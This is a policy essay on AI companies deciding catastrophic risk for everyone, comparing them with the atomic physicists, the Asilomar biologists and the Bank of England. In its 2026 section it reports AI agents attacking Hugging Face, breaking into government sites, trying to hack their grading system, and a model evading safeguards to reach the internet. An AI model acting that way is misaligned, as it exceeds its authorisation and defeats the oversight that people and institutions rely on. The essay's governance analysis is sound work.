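Real companies are more complicated, because some people join them out of fear of AI. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September warning that AI could kill everyone, presumably did not think AI was harmless when he worked there. Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," according to International Business Times. People like this build AI anyway because they think it will be safer if they are the ones who build it. Amodei writes that Anthropic, if run in the right way, could reduce the overall risk compared with a world without it.

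He may be right. But believing in their own carefulness also leads people to start AI companies. If three founders each think their own company is the most careful, at least two of them are wrong, and each new company gives the others another reason to hurry. Amodei also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Zvi Mowshowitz of thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks it can, or how he would discover he was wrong.

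### Profit and removal

AI executives also make money from going ahead with AI development. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each of Anthropic's seven founders held between 241 million and 246 million shares at the end of September, including some stock options. If the share price moves by a dollar, the value of each founder's holding changes by up to about a quarter of a billion dollars.

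*How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) recommends that policymakers listen to Amodei but remember that he has "significant skin in the game". This advice is sensible but takes some care to apply. An executive's warning that his product is dangerous seems to go against his interests, which usually makes a speaker more credible, but it can also help sell the product or keep out smaller rivals. His claim that the danger is manageable clearly suits his interests, so it needs more outside support.

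Amodei has said that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can remove board members and even him, according to TweakTown's *Anthropic's CEO confirms he can be fired as CEO*. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds no direct power to dismiss him in the company's prospectus. But the trust can elect and remove the directors who fill a majority of the board's seats, and those directors could presumably dismiss him. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, so the trust is a more serious check than most companies have.

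Anthropic's governance structure still has gaps. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reports that the trust agreement is not public and that the trustees choose their own successors. In October, before Anthropic sold shares to the public, the trust was entitled to fill four of the board's seven seats but had left one empty. The directors it had chosen therefore had three of the six votes, and the chief executive could break a tie. According to the prospectus for the November share sale, the founders, acting together, also have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters.

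OpenAI's history shows that a board's formal power to dismiss a chief executive may mean little in practice. In November 2023 its board used its full authority to dismiss Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Employees and investors, many of whom had money at stake, had the real influence over the outcome, and the public had no part in his removal or return.

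### The physicists and the atmosphere

The scientists who built the atomic bomb had to judge whether it might destroy the world. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that the heat of the explosion could make nitrogen in the air fuse and start a reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon concluded that this was extremely unlikely. Teller and two others later supported his conclusion by calculating that the heated air would always lose energy faster than the reaction could supply it.

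They dated their written report August 1946, 13 months after the first test. Even then, they thought more work was highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

The physicists took the danger seriously and got the answer right, but they alone decided how much risk the world should bear. If Arthur Compton really set a limit of three in a million, it allowed for about 6,900 expected deaths in a world of 2.3 billion people. Almost none of those people knew that a bomb existed. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president, three months before the test. The war did require secrecy, but the case shows that a government can run a project without giving voters, or even most elected officials, any say in its risks.

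One correct calculation is also limited evidence of good judgement. In 1954 American weapons scientists tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that they expected to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. Fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. These scientists had much the same expertise as those of 1945, and more data. An error of this size about whether the 1945 test would ignite the atmosphere could have killed everyone.

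### The biologists at Asilomar

Molecular biologists showed in the 1970s that experts can halt their own research. Paul Berg planned to combine DNA from a monkey virus with DNA that could enter a common gut bacterium. He postponed the work after colleagues objected, and led the group that called for the 1974 moratorium. At Asilomar, about 140 people, most of them scientists, agreed to match the precautions for each experiment to its estimated danger. The US National Institutes of Health turned their conclusions into guidelines in 1976, and laboratories that broke them could lose federal funding.

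This is the best historical case for trusting technologists, but the biologists had advantages that AI developers lack. They lost a few months of research by waiting, and hardly any of them had companies to run then. Most also depended on one public funder that could enforce the rules. The first large biotechnology firms came later, and the federal guidelines did not bind privately funded research.

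The organisers also kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda, partly so that the meeting could agree on laboratory safety. Specialists can reasonably narrow a question to answer it, but the public might have thought the omitted questions more important. Cambridge's residents got a hearing only because their mayor and council insisted.

Later experience suggested that the biologists had overestimated the danger, and the government relaxed the guidelines. It could do this because the rules and the evidence were public. Precautions are easier to tighten or loosen when outsiders can examine them.

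### Breaches and pauses in 2026

The July attack on Hugging Face raises a more basic problem than restraint, which is that a company may not know what its own agents are doing. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack between 11 and 13 July, according to the technical report the company published in August. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, and only then moved to contain them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. They had also tried, as Amodei describes, to break into the system that graded their work.

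Even a well-intentioned company cannot restrain something it does not know is happening. OpenAI was fairly open afterwards, and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own accounts on the same day as OpenAI's.

The company then paused some of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman later said that it had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security. Business Standard reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI writes in *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause had "a real competitive cost".

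These pauses are evidence that a company in a race will sometimes stop without being ordered to. But each followed a failure, and OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

OpenAI seems to have handled GPT-6.1 Astra better, because it acted on a test result before the public was exposed to the model. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. But outsiders learned of the decision from a newspaper. If the results had been slightly better and OpenAI had released the model, they might never have known there was a decision to question.

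Anthropic announced a six-week training delay on 30 November and described it as purely a precaution. Mathur reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, and that it had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Smaller research projects continued. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that the company also postponed the general release of some advanced models and promised to extend the training delay if it was not satisfied by January.

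Anthropic will decide whether it is satisfied. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or will see training begin. The embedded evaluators might be able to confirm both if they had the full access Anthropic promised.

The newsletter also found that Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus. Because a false statement in a prospectus can lead to legal trouble, the newsletter argues that the company did delay something. The legal risk is good evidence of the delay, and it also shows whom the company must answer to. An investor who lost money because of a false date could sue, but someone who merely lives with the risk from AI has no similar remedy if a safety essay turns out to be wrong.

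The delay may not have cost much either. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning it made the news. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't prove that investors welcomed the delay, but they did not panic. Six weeks is also much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk.

Disclosure has sometimes been very slow. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer. The breach of the Medicare portal was not disclosed for months. During that time, people who depend on Medicare could not ask what had happened, and voters formed opinions about AI companies without knowing about it. New York's 72-hour reporting rule does not take effect until January 2027. A company that can keep an incident to itself for months also controls what everyone else, including anyone trying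 to estimate the risk, knows about its safety record.

### What the leaders say about their own authority

AI executives rarely claim a right to decide for everyone. In a *60 Minutes* interview broadcast by CBS in November 2025, Amodei admitted that "no one" had elected him or Altman, a remark that was still circulating in 2026. According to Fortune, he also said in the interview that his discomfort with so few people making these decisions was one reason he had always supported regulation.

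He went further in September, when he said in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that it was "very strange" that a private company is building this technology. When the interviewer asked if he would give it up to the government, he replied, "To the right combination of governments." He feared that one government could abuse AI as easily as one company could, so he preferred some kind of joint oversight by several elected governments to giving either one the final say. He was unsure, though, about actually handing the technology over.

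Obsolete criticizes Amodei's position by asking readers to imagine an entrepreneur who was the first to develop nuclear weapons and was merely open to governments having a say in their use. It also points out that Amodei described joint governance as "the work of years" but has written that AI powerful enough to rival a country of geniuses could arrive as soon as next year. If both forecasts are right, he and a few others will have made the main decisions before governments are ready.

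This criticism is partly unfair, because Amodei has asked for a law that would let public authorities block his own models, and an executive who wanted to keep all the power would be unlikely to propose one. But his company continues to build the technology in the meantime, based on its own judgement that this is better than stopping.

Altman also says the decision belongs to others. In a post on 30 November, he wrote that "soon society will have to decide how much smarter than people" AI should become, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). In 2023 OpenAI said that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems must have strong public oversight, but its latest essay does not call for such oversight.

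Ramos suggests that a government could remove much of the suspicion by calling for the slowdown itself. When a company asks for one, people reasonably wonder what it stands to gain. An elected government has its own interests too, but people can eventually vote it out.

### When experts may decide

Democracies often let experts make important decisions. In Britain, a Bank of England committee of nine, including four members from outside the Bank, sets interest rates. The elected government chooses the inflation target, currently 2%, and the committee votes on how to meet it. Politicians therefore make the value judgement and leave the factual judgements to a panel of specialists whose errors are at least partly independent.

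The table compares the committee with an AI company that decides alone.

| Condition | Bank of England committee | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Parliament created it; the government sets its target | Founders and investors created it; it chooses its own risk tolerance |
| Limits | It cannot change the target | It can rewrite its voluntary safety policy |
| Disclosure | It publishes every member's vote | It mostly decides what to publish and when |
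| Review | Parliament questions its members | Outside evaluators work on terms the company accepts |
| Removal | Members serve fixed terms, and elected ministers help choose their successors | Its board may dismiss the chief executive; the public cannot |

A similar committee for AI would need a mandate that states how much risk is allowed. After hearing from a citizens' board, a legislature could decide that the yearly chance of catastrophe must stay below 1 in 10,000. Eleven specialists could then judge whether each major training run or release stays within that limit. They would have to sell any shares in AI companies first, and the legislature should choose people who use different methods and did not all come from the same few laboratories.

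The committee should not be able to raise the limit, even if it thinks the public is too timid. It could be allowed to halt a project for 30 days in an emergency, but the halt would then lapse unless the legislature or a court confirmed it, so that a few nervous experts could not ban a technology by themselves. Developers could still be more careful than the committee required, so Anthropic could delay its training for six weeks without asking anyone.

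Each committee member should publish a risk estimate with reasons, because a 6 to 5 vote alone would not show whether the minority thought the risk slightly too high or a hundred times too high. Developers would have to report serious incidents within a few days. Some technical details might need to stay secret because they would help attackers, but a second group with security clearance could read them and check the committee's work. The wartime physicists had a good reason for secrecy, but someone from outside the project could still have reviewed their work.

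The rules for removing committee members are the hardest condition to get right. If a minister can dismiss a specialist for an unwelcome estimate, the committee will soon start giving estimates the minister likes. But if nobody can dismiss its members, a few people will still be deciding for everyone. A reasonable compromise would be fixed terms, with dismissal for hiding evidence or having a conflict of interest. The legislature could keep the power to change the risk limit or abolish the committee.

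A national committee would still leave out most of the people at risk. Having several democracies each appoint some of the members would be one way to carry out Amodei's idea of joint oversight. The members would also be less likely to share the same errors, since they would come from more than one country's laboratories and institutions. People in countries that did not take part would still have no vote, but they could read the committee's estimates, and their governments could challenge them.
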